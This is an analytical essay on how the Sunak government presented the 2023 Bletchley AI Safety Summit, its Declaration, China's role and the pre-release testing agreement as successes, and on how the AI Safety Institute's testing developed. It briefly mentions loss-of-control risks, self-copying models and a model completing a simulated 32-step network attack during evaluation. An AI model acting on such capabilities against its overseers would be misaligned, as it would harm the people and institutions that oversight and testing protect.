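# How the Sunak government presented the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit as a success

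## The summit, the people who spoke for it and what they claimed

The British government held the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where Alan Turing and others broke German codes during the Second World War. About 150 people took part, including ministers, company executives, academics and members of civil society groups, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The summit was about frontier AI, the government's name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had called the meeting. In his speech at the closing press conference, he named four achievements and said he believed they would "tip the balance in favour of humanity".

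### Why Sunak called it, and how it ran

In the autumn of 2023 ChatGPT was less than a year old. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, reported that the models of the day could write fluent prose and working code and scored highly on many school exams. They were also improving fast. GPT-3.5 did worse than most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4, which OpenAI released only months later, did about as well as the median person. But the models stated falsehoods with confidence, and AI agents, which use a model to pursue a goal over many steps, often got stuck in loops. The best models cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, and the paper forecast that this would rise to hundreds of millions or even billions.

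The worry arose from growing spending on AI models. Developers knew that more computing power and data would make a model better at predicting the next word of a text, the task they train it on, but they could not tell beforehand which new abilities would come with the improvement. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, made this point to MPs on 8 November, in evidence that appears in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He told them that GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost $60 million to train, and that he expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they would release in 2024. He called the period before those releases "the calm before the storm".

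Sunak had heard something similar from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whom he met in Downing Street in May 2023. He recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "the pace of development was surprising even to them". He announced the summit on 7 June, a week after dozens of experts had publicly likened the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons. In its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government promised that those attending would "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks". At that point Sunak also wanted a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023).

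Preparation was quick and at first unconvincing. On 10 August the government appointed Clifford and a former senior diplomat, Jonathan Black, to lead the negotiations. The law firm Akin Gump pointed out that day, in *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), that the summit still had no final date or guest list, and that outsiders could not tell what it was supposed to produce. The government published the dates and five objectives on 4 September. Sunak set out his own aims in a speech on 26 October, six days before the summit opened.

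The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 27 governments besides the host, including China's, as well as seven multilateral bodies and more than 40 academic and civil society organisations. Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

All the delegates met together on the first day. Morning roundtables covered four kinds of risk: misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and harm from the spread of AI through society. In the afternoon the delegates discussed what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do about these risks. On the second day the summit split into two meetings. Sunak chaired a small group, and The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) reported that it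 would hold one session for selected governments and international bodies and another for leading AI companies. Ministers from all 28 countries could attend a parallel meeting chaired by Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. The split matters for two of the government's claims, because the agreement on testing came from Sunak's group and the agreement on a science report came from Donelan's meeting.

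### Four speakers and their interests

Most of the public case for the summit came from four people, and none of them was a disinterested observer.

Sunak had the most at stake politically. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted the jobs of former ministers, called him the summit's "driving force" in its *Business appointment application* (2025). It was considering his request, 14 months after he left office, to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies at Bletchley. He told the committee he would give the pay to a charity he had founded with his wife, and he took up the role in 2025. The committee barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic until two years after he left office. It noted that some of his policies could be seen as helping a company like Anthropic, but it found no sign that he had taken any decision in expectation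 of the job, and it did not think the job could reasonably be seen as a reward. Apart from large events, his one recorded meeting with the company as prime minister was the group discussion of May 2023. The appointment is therefore poor evidence about his motives in 2023, but a better reason to be careful with what he has said about the summit since.

Donelan, whose department hosted the event, opened the first day with the speech *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, calling the arrival of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment in humanity's history". Like Sunak, she was an elected politician defending her own government's project.

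Clifford was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies, and chaired ARIA, a government research funding agency. TIME reported in 2024 that he had also helped design the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's new team for AI safety research. His work on the summit itself lasted about ten weeks, with a fortnight's handover. When an MP asked why he was not staying on to work for the AI Safety Institute, which was taking over from the taskforce, he answered that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". He later became vice-chair of the institute's advisory board and worked on AI policy for the Labour government that replaced Sunak's.

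Ian Hogarth chaired the taskforce, which had £100 million and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He was a technology investor with stakes in more than 50 AI companies. Two months before his appointment in June 2023, he published an essay warning that the race towards "God-like" AI could, at worst, destroy humanity. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he described his taskforce as the most significant effort on AI safety by any country. He took no salary and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built the largest models. Sarah Munby (2023), the department's senior civil servant, told a House of Lords committee that October that she and Hogarth had signed a statement covering each of his potential conflicts of interest, but she declined to publish it on grounds of commercial sensitivity. One known sale was his stake in Anthropic, which he had backed early.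 He gave up a great deal of money by selling it after he joined the government, when the company was worth a few billion dollars. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it might soon be worth $900 billion.

### The aims of 26 October and the claims of 2 November

Sunak set out what he hoped for in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), which he gave at the Royal Society, and what he thought he had got in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Side by side they look like this:

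| Aim, 26 October | Achievement claimed, 2 November |
|---|---|
| The first international statement on the nature of AI's risks | The Bletchley Declaration, which every country present endorsed, including the US and China |
| A global expert panel to publish a report on the state of AI science | Agreement by all the countries to nominate experts, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair |
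| Deeper partnerships with AI companies | A "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and companies to test new models before release |
| No matching aim | A series of summits, with South Korea and France as the next hosts |

In the first two rows, the claims closely match the aims. In the third, the claim goes well beyond the aim. On 26 October Sunak described ensuring that AI systems "are safe before they are released" as an "ultimate goal". A week later he presented an agreement on pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before the public can use it. The last row was new to Sunak's list, but the government's September objectives had included "a forward process for international collaboration".

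How much credit Sunak deserves for delivering what he promised on 26 October depends on how uncertain the outcome still was then. Clifford and Black had begun talking to other governments in early September, and Donelan told delegates on the first morning of the summit that countries had agreed the Declaration before they arrived. So when Sunak promised to "push hard" for an international statement, his negotiators had probably nearly finished it.

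### Three meanings of success

People who called the summit a success could mean that it went better than expected, that it delivered what the government had announced, or that it changed what governments and companies did later. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Clifford argued that the summit beat expectations. When an MP asked him for its main accomplishments, he began by saying that it had put AI safety on the international agenda. He said that if anyone had asked his team in the summer whether they would be happy with that as the main outcome, "we probably would have". He then went through the same four results as Sunak, in the same order, and called them "probably at the upper end of what we hoped for".

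That answer is candid but also convenient, because Clifford was judging his own negotiation, two days before he left the job, against hopes that only he and his colleagues could report. Outsiders do confirm that expectations had been low. *The Spectator* recalled "much sneering about whether anyone would even turn up" in *Sunak's Bletchley Park gamble pays off* (2023). Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, reached nearly the same verdict as Clifford in almost the same words. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023), Gill wrote that two weeks earlier the package of announcements would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". Important guests had confirmed very late, and the American government's own AI announcements that week could have made Britain look lightweight.

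Gill praised the summit for meeting aims that Gill called narrow. Part of that praise rests on a mistake. Gill counted cheerful news coverage as a win for Sunak because Sunak had supposedly warned beforehand that the overarching risk was a loss of public trust in AI. That warning does not appear in the speech Gill cited. It comes from the discussion paper, which states that it is not government policy.

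Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, judged the summit by an even lower standard. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that the alternative to Bletchley was no meeting at all, and that by comparison the event was a very good idea, well executed, if "more a conference than a summit". Both verdicts seem right, but a government can beat low expectations without achieving very much. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society groups who had wanted a different agenda were calling the event a "missed opportunity".

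On 9 November, the government reported the summit's results to Parliament in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, made the statement, which lists results under each of the five September objectives. Under the objective of a shared understanding of the risks, it cites the Declaration. Under the objective on steps that individual organisations should take, it cites the safety policies that seven companies had published. Under the last objective, showing how safe AI could do good, it mostly lists British spending, such as £118 million for AI skills.

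The summit passed that test, but it would have been hard to fail, because the objectives called for an understanding, a process and "areas for potential collaboration", and two days of civil discussion could supply most of that. The earlier promises were harder to keep. When the UK government announced the venue, it spoke of "rapid, targeted measures" for safety. The testing agreement can fairly count as one such measure, if companies and governments kept to it. The global regulator and the research centre that Sunak had reportedly wanted in June were in neither the September objectives nor his October speech, and by then he was saying that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". So "we delivered what we announced" is true of the autumn's announcements but only partly true of the summer's ambitions.

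The largest claims were predictions. Sunak thought the summit would tip the balance in humanity's favour because its four achievements showed "the political will and the capability to control this technology". Nobody could have known on 2 November whether he was right. The achievements were at best evidence of political will, because the capability would depend on what the new institute could do with models that did not yet exist. Clifford was more modest in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview some months later. He said the organisers had always expected the part of the agreement that included every country to be "thin". "It's small, but it's important," he said, because it fixed some shared language while China was still willing to agree to it.

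Scully showed no such modesty in his statement to Parliament one week after the summit ended, in which he said it had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". Gill, writing at about the same time, thought British influence might already have peaked, because other countries would host the next meetings, most of the leading companies were American, and the voluntary arrangements made at Bletchley could soon give way to American and European rules. Donelan had asked in her opening speech how future generations would judge the delegates' work at the summit, and whether the delegates would have "done enough to protect them".

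## The "world-first" declaration and China's signature

Sunak put the Bletchley Declaration at the top of his list of achievements. He and his colleagues all called it a first, though they differed on what it was the first of. When Donelan opened the summit, she called it the world's first international statement on frontier AI. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release issued the same day, described it as a "world-first agreement" among leading AI nations, including the United States and China, on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. Sunak went further in his closing speech. After listing social harms such as bias and misinformation, misuse by bad actors, and the loss of control over AI, he presented the Declaration as the first international statement "about the nature of all those risks". On 8 November, Clifford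 told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that all 28 countries had signed, "including, for the first time, the US and China".

By the time of the summit, governments had been agreeing on texts about AI for more than four years. At least five of those texts are relevant to the "world-first" claim, and Britain had joined all five.

### What governments had already agreed

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for AI in May 2019. The OECD (2019) presented them as the first intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI, meant to make AI systems "robust, safe, fair and trustworthy". Its 36 members signed up, along with Romania and five Latin American countries. The signatories included the United States but not China, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*.

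China accepted similar principles a month later as a member of the G20 (2019), the group of large economies that also includes Britain and the United States. Ministers from every member met in Tsukuba, Japan, that June and adopted non-binding AI principles drawn from the OECD's. On safety, the principles call for AI systems that keep working properly under foreseeable misuse and "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". They also call on those who build and run AI to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". China accepted that too, which suggests that a government can sign a non-binding AI text without committing itself to much.

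G20 leaders reaffirmed the principles in New Delhi in September 2023, less than two months before Bletchley. The Bletchley Declaration borrowed from the New Delhi text. Both documents list almost the same concerns in the same order, from human rights, transparency and explainability to privacy and data protection. Both also recommend a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, in nearly identical words. So China and the United States had already accepted some of the Declaration's language together.

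The United States and China had also both signed a statement on military AI that year. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) describes the outcome of a two-day conference in The Hague in February, where governments agreed to put the responsible use of military AI higher on the political agenda. More than 60 countries signed, including these two, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives a lower count of 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

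Taken literally, Clifford's "for the first time" is wrong, but he may have meant only that the two powers had never before signed a statement about frontier AI. In the same answer he told the MPs that AI had already come up at the G7, the UN and the OECD, and that there was "a line in the G20 communiqué", though the communiqué's text on AI was longer than that.

The text with the most signatories weakens the claim less, because the United States was not one of them. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, and Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021) names Britain and China among them. The United States rejoined UNESCO only in July 2023, after a five-year absence, Lee reported for the Associated Press.

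None of these documents singles out the most capable models. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes Britain and the United States, did so on 30 October 2023, two days before the Declaration came out. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance for companies and others building "the most advanced AI systems". The code's list of dangers that developers should test for is more specific than anything in the Declaration. It covers help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, and disinformation. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), Sunak and the other six leaders welcomed the code and said they looked forward to the British summit.

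| Text | Date | United States | China | Specifically about the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | May 2019 | Yes | No | No |
| G20 principles | June 2019 | Yes | Yes | No |
| UNESCO recommendation | November 2021 | No | Yes | No |
| Call to action on military AI | February 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| G7 code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

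Only the Declaration, in the bottom row, has a yes in every column. It was the first of these texts in which the United States and China both addressed the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The press release comes close to making this claim, because it names both countries and the subject. Donelan's version is true only if "frontier AI" means something different from the G7's "most advanced AI systems", and it is hard to see what the difference would be.

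Sunak's version of the claim holds up least well. The G7 code, published on the Monday of the same week, already covered bias, misuse and self-copying models. Sunak knew of the G7's work, because he cited it later in the speech as a basis for the testing agreement. The Declaration contains little about the nature of the risks beyond attributing them to misuse or problems of control and adding that the capabilities behind them "are not fully understood". This weakens the possible defence that the Declaration is about the nature of the risks, whereas the code tells developers what to look for.

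### What the Declaration commits anyone to

About two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely got that wording. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments said that the most significant capabilities of frontier models carry a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation.

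This was a diplomatic success. Donelan told the delegates that the existence of some of the risks was "contentious and polarizing", yet governments as different as those of India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and China accepted the word "catastrophic". They agreed only that such harm was possible, and did not define it or estimate how likely it was or when it might come. The Declaration does not mention human extinction, which was the focus of the experts' warning just before Sunak called the summit.

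The undertakings are looser still. The governments "resolve" to work together towards safe AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and keep up a global dialogue. Their agenda for frontier risk is to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and for each country to develop policies to deal with them, including better ways of testing models and more expertise inside government. They also assign the developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and control harmful capabilities.

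Almost every sentence about action in the Declaration is worded so that governments can avoid acting. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, and the text refers twice to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The most concrete promise is to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which leaves each government to decide whether acting is appropriate. The only deadline is to meet again in 2024. The Declaration sets no required tests, no level of danger at which a developer must stop, and no budget, and it appoints nobody to check whether governments do what they resolved to do. It does not mention military uses.

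The declaration also leaves out open-source models, and it seems fairly clear that this helped the governments agree on a common statement. When the committee's chair asked which points had been hardest to agree on, Clifford first mentioned whether developers should release their full models for anyone to use. Supporters think openness makes powerful systems easier to inspect and stops a few American companies from controlling them, while opponents think nobody can take back a dangerous model once it has been released. Clifford said the issue had come up in the negotiations over the text and in the roundtables, and he expected it to be one of the hardest for policymakers.

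The MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford whether the Declaration was binding. He answered that it was a communiqué and "the sense of the countries", not a treaty, and that it created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. Sunak and Clifford both used the word "signed", which slightly overstates the formality. The published text ends with a list of "the countries represented", 28 plus the European Union, and a note that New Zealand joined in October 2024.

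Clifford's description is accurate, and he volunteered in the same session that the negotiators had had to keep the text "relatively high-level". The press release is harder to defend on this point. In it, the UK government said the countries had agreed to manage the risks "through a new joint global effort". But in the Declaration they agreed to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", a phrase that occurs four times in the text. The new parts were the later summits and the research network, and the network was supposed to include existing collaborations.

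### Whether to invite China

Inviting China was the summit's most disputed decision in Britain, and much of the opposition came from Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him the week before the summit asking him to withdraw the invitation. She wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" there, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*.

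*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes Truss's main argument, that the Chinese government sees AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". As a precedent, she cited the British government's 2020 decision, made partly because of such worries, to remove equipment made by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from the country's 5G networks. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Truss wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. Others likened the government's position to "appeasement", according to Forrest and Devlin's *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023).

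Sunak answered that a serious strategy for AI safety has to begin with all the leading AI powers. Clifford similarly told ChinaTalk that an international conversation about governing AI would not have been credible if Britain had not at least invited China. He said that he and others from the summit team had gone to Beijing expecting China to be hard to persuade, but found themselves "pushing on an open door". At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, their hosts presented a list of dangers that he could have found on a Western AI safety forum, including models that copy themselves and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He said the Chinese side was keen to send academics and companies as well as officials.

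That is useful evidence that the two sides could talk, but it comes from one negotiator's account of selected meetings. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him, was not surprised by the overlap. He thought people anywhere who take AI safety seriously draw on the same discussions.

In his closing speech, Sunak recalled that some people had said Britain should not invite China, and others that it could never reach an agreement with China. "Both were wrong," he said. China's signature, which came within a week or so of Truss's letter, disproved the second group's prediction, but it could not refute the first group's judgement that the invitation was unwise. Truss had argued that China would not keep its word, not that it would refuse to sign.

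Truss's objection has a different weakness, which is that the Declaration contains almost nothing China could break. But the government could not make much use of this reply, because it also lowers the value of China's signature. If China risked nothing by signing, its signature is evidence that it was willing to discuss frontier risk and accept some common wording, but only weak evidence that it would restrain its own developers. On security, where Truss's worries were most concrete, the government's arrangements were closer to her view than Sunak's speech suggested.

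### Separate rooms on the second day

China took part fully in the first day. On the second, its minister joined Donelan's meeting but not Sunak's session on testing.

The MP Aaron Bell told Clifford that early reports said China had refused to sign up to testing and missed the second day altogether, but that the Chinese had then said their minister was there. Clifford replied that there had been "no disagreement". He said the testing session had always been for "like-minded" countries, meaning the G7 and a few other partners. The National had reported before the summit that Sunak would hold a session for selected governments, so Clifford did not invent the plan afterwards to cover a Chinese refusal.

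He gave two reasons for it. The first was that the countries in the room had similar values and a long history of security cooperation, which mattered because the testing would be "quite intrusive". The second was that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so the companies were "in two separate universes".

The security argument is much stronger than the other. A government that wants to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon will not share the results with a rival. The universes were less separate than Clifford claimed, because anyone can download an open-source model, wherever its developer does business. He knew this, since in the interview some months later he said the most compelling American argument against open-source models was that China would be much further behind without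 them.

Bell asked what it would mean for the world if China stayed outside the testing regime. Clifford stressed that he was no expert, but he thought China already had stricter rules for its companies than any Western country, partly because a state without free speech has to control its models tightly. He said the two systems' standards might converge over time, but China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime.

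China was not part of the testing agreement, the only agreement at Bletchley that asked companies to do something. Sunak did not conceal this. He attributed the agreement to "like-minded governments" and never claimed that China was one of them. But he also never mentioned China's absence, and a listener who had just heard that all the leading AI powers had signed the Declaration could easily have missed it.

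### A thin layer and a narrow window

Clifford was more open about this split in his ChinaTalk interview than any minister had been. He said Bletchley had a "thin" global layer of cooperation and a Western one that was "quite thick and getting thicker". The Declaration belonged to the global layer and the testing agreement to the Western one.

Clifford also thought China had signed because it felt far behind in AI in the autumn of 2023. American limits on exports of advanced chips seemed to be working, and a country that is behind has reason to join a conversation about rules. By the time of the interview, Huawei's chips were catching up faster than people had expected and Chinese confidence was returning. If the summit had taken place in May 2024, he said, "I don't know if we would've gotten even that," though he added that he might be too pessimistic. If he was right, China's signature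 owed a good deal to timing and did not mean that Sunak had started a lasting partnership. Clifford also accepted as fair Schneider's objection that it is not hard to get countries to agree that a new technology is a big deal, and that the difficulty would come when someone proposed limits.

The next summit was held in Seoul in May 2024. The United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union endorsed the statement from the ministers' meeting, which included a plan to work out when the risks from a model become severe. China attended the meeting but did not endorse the statement. In Paris in February 2025, China endorsed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain did not. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China were both among the dozens of countries that endorsed the closing declaration.

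China went on endorsing general statements about AI, including the one in Paris that Britain refused to sign, so the window did not close entirely, as Clifford had feared it would. In Seoul, however, China turned down a more specific text about dangerous models. The talks on military AI took a similar course. China had backed the modest call to action in The Hague, but at the next conference in that series, held in Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries, including Britain and the United States, endorsed guidelines on human control, risk assessment and safeguards against using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. China was one of about 30 countries that did not, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*.

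## The promise that governments would test AI models before release

In his closing speech, Sunak complained that only the companies developing new models were testing them for safety. Under the testing agreement, he said, like-minded governments and AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released".

Clifford gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee two reasons for wanting governments to test models before release. Companies do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, and they are short of time. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but it had no serious rival then, and Clifford expected "very large" commercial pressure to release the next version early.

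### What the companies agreed to

The text of the agreement is *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a short statement that Britain issued as chair of the summit. Clifford described the agreement to MPs six days later, and Scully did so in a written statement to Parliament the next day. Hogarth (2024) gave another account in February in *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report. Their accounts differ on what the companies had agreed to do.

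| Account | What the companies had agreed to |
|---|---|
| Sunak, 2 November 2023 | To work with governments on testing new models before release |
| Testing statement, 2 November 2023 | That collaborating with governments on testing was important |
| Clifford, 8 November 2023 | To give governments access to models so that they could test for extreme risks before release |
| Scully, 9 November 2023 | To support independent testing of their next models, and to let the new institute test them before release |
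| Hogarth, 5 February 2024 | That governments should test their models before release |

The testing statement is the weakest of the five. In it, governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They acknowledged that somebody must rigorously assess new models before and after release. According to the statement, developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests, while governments recognise "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders test the models too. The governments also planned to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with other countries where they safely could.

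The statement contains no commitment by any company to give anyone a model, and the word "access" does not appear in it. It sets no minimum period for testing before a release and includes no promise to delay a release if the tests go badly. Sunak's "work together on testing" is a generous but defensible summary of this. Clifford's account is not defensible, because he told Dawn Butler that anyone who read the statement would see that the companies "agree to provide access", and they made no such agreement in it. He was more candid about its force, saying in his next answer that it was not a law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

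The statement also gives Britain little claim on American models. The governments accepted a role in testing models "developed within their countries", and most of the companies were American. The statement preserves the responsibilities of countries where companies deploy their models, but gives those countries no right to test them first. An American company and the American government both later argued that American models were a matter for the United States.

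The companies may have promised more in private. Sunak separately welcomed their agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", and Scully's statement mentions "commitments" from them to allow testing before release. But the companies were vaguer in public. In a press release, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, executives from seven of them praised the institute and looked forward to working with it, and none mentioned giving it an unreleased model. The likeliest explanation is that the companies told ministers they would cooperate, nobody settled the terms, and the government reported this as a firmer promise than it was. Hogarth later moved closer to the published text. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, which he wrote in May 2024, the companies had only "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations".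 (The AI Safety Institute took its present name in 2025.)

The accounts also differ on how many companies there were. The statement lists ten names, but Google and Google DeepMind are the same business, so officials counted nine. Clifford said Britain had invited the seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, plus the French company Mistral and one of Elon Musk's companies. He called Musk's company X, but the statement lists xAI. One news report left out xAI and counted Google and Google DeepMind as one company, so it gave the total as eight but listed nine names.

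### The institute's claims to be first

An agreement to test models is of little use without people who can test them. In his speech of 26 October, Sunak presented Britain as the leader in this. He said that it would have the world's first AI Safety Institute, that it had put more money into AI safety than any other country, and that the companies had "uniquely in the world" given it privileged access to their models.

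The claim about the institute is accurate, though Sunak announced Britain's only six days before the United States announced its own. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, announced the American institute on 1 November, the day before Britain formally launched its institute. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the American institute would be inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Sunak already had the Frontier AI Taskforce to build his from. Hogarth recalled that the technology department had employed a single AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers.

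The institute was still unfinished at the time of the summit. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, told MPs that it was "in many ways" fully up and running, but said a moment later that he "would not say that it is fully operational".

Sunak gave no figures for other countries to support his claim about money. The £100 million covered two financial years, and Mian said the government would continue at that level until the end of the decade. The claim is still plausible. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

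The claim about access was premature. On 26 October Sunak said that the companies had "already trusted" Britain with access. Clifford said two weeks later that three leading companies had agreed over the summer to give access, but that the detailed agreements were still "being negotiated". He called them "hugely complex" because of the commercial secrets and security questions. The institute did have some access by then, and no other country seems to have had a comparable arrangement. The American institute reached its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024).

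Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, thought Britain was already behind in another respect. Harris had said that the American institute would issue technical guidance to regulators on matters such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination by algorithms. When Clark asked whether the British institute would do the same, Mian said it was too early to be definite. Clark put to Mian Donelan's claim that Britain could move "a lot quicker" than the Americans because it already had an organisation in place, adding, "but we are already behind". Mian replied, "On safety, we are moving very quickly."

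Clark's argument was stronger than Mian's. Britain's standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms was voluntary, and Clark pointed out that it had produced only six reports in more than a year. Mian did not dispute the number. He argued that existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner, were already applying their powers to AI without needing directions. But the American guidance was still only a plan, and Clark's point does not undermine Sunak's claim about testing models, where Britain was ahead.

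### How the testing began

Clifford told the committee that governments should test a model in whatever form the public will get it. For a chatbot, that means testing through the chat window. If a company plans to let anyone download the whole model, the testers need the whole model. If customers will be able to retrain it on their own data, the testers need to try that too. The institute was not asking for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when the public would not get them. It also had an assurance that companies would not use its questions in future versions, because the questions might be dangerous.

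*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, two of the institute's leaders, describes three main testing methods. The institute runs automated tests of hundreds of questions to measure a model's abilities quickly. Experts in a particular threat then probe the model in depth. In the slowest method, the institute gives ordinary users, such as computer science undergraduates, an AI model and measures whether it helps them complete a potentially harmful task.

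In February 2024 Hogarth reported that the institute had started testing "models from leading AI companies" before release. He did not name the companies or the models.

Two months later Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not cooperating. According to a summary of the story in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had given the institute access before a release. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without letting the institute test it first. "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement," said Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. A spokesperson for Meta argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. People at other companies worried about leaks of trade secrets and slower releases.

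The newsletter was harsher than the Politico story it summarised. It listed OpenAI and Meta among companies that had "failed" to share their models, but Politico's sources were talking about models the two companies had not yet released. Readers then asked whether any company had broken a promise. One suspected that Politico had misunderstood the agreement. Another thought the companies had probably made some verbal commitment and violated its spirit, since none denied it when reporters called, but had not broken a specific written promise. The newsletter's editors rewrote its opening to make clearer how little evidence there was of a commitment.

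That second reader's view fits the documents best. Politico may have been too harsh on the facts. One online commentator reported that people at the institute and at one of the companies had said privately that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early, but outsiders cannot check this. The institute's own account supports a good part of Politico's story. In his May 2024 report, Hogarth wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies, but he could point to only one frontier model that the institute had tested before its release, which was a slow start six months after Sunak's announcement.

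The institute's access to models then improved. Axios reported in August that Anthropic was sharing some of its models with the institute, and in November Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it on testing their most advanced models. They said the institute had tested 16 models in its first year. That number is limited evidence that Sunak's promise was kept, because the institute also tests models that are already public, and Ilott and Leung did not say how many of the 16 it had tested before release. They also stressed that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe.

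### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Mythos models

Google DeepMind, the first company to cooperate, was the next to face a complaint. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing it of breaking its safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, was about commitments that Google and others had made at the 2024 Seoul summit, including a promise to "publicly report" what their models could do and what risks they posed. So the lawmakers were not accusing Google of breaking the Bletchley agreement.

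In response to the letter, Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute and other outside experts, but that the institute had received it only after the release on 25 March. By Google's account, the British government had no chance to give one of the most important models of 2025 the pre-release testing promised at Bletchley.

In April 2026 the institute published the results of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic had given it early access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Sunak and Clifford had described this kind of work in 2023, with a government team examining a powerful model for a specific danger to national security while few people could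 use it.

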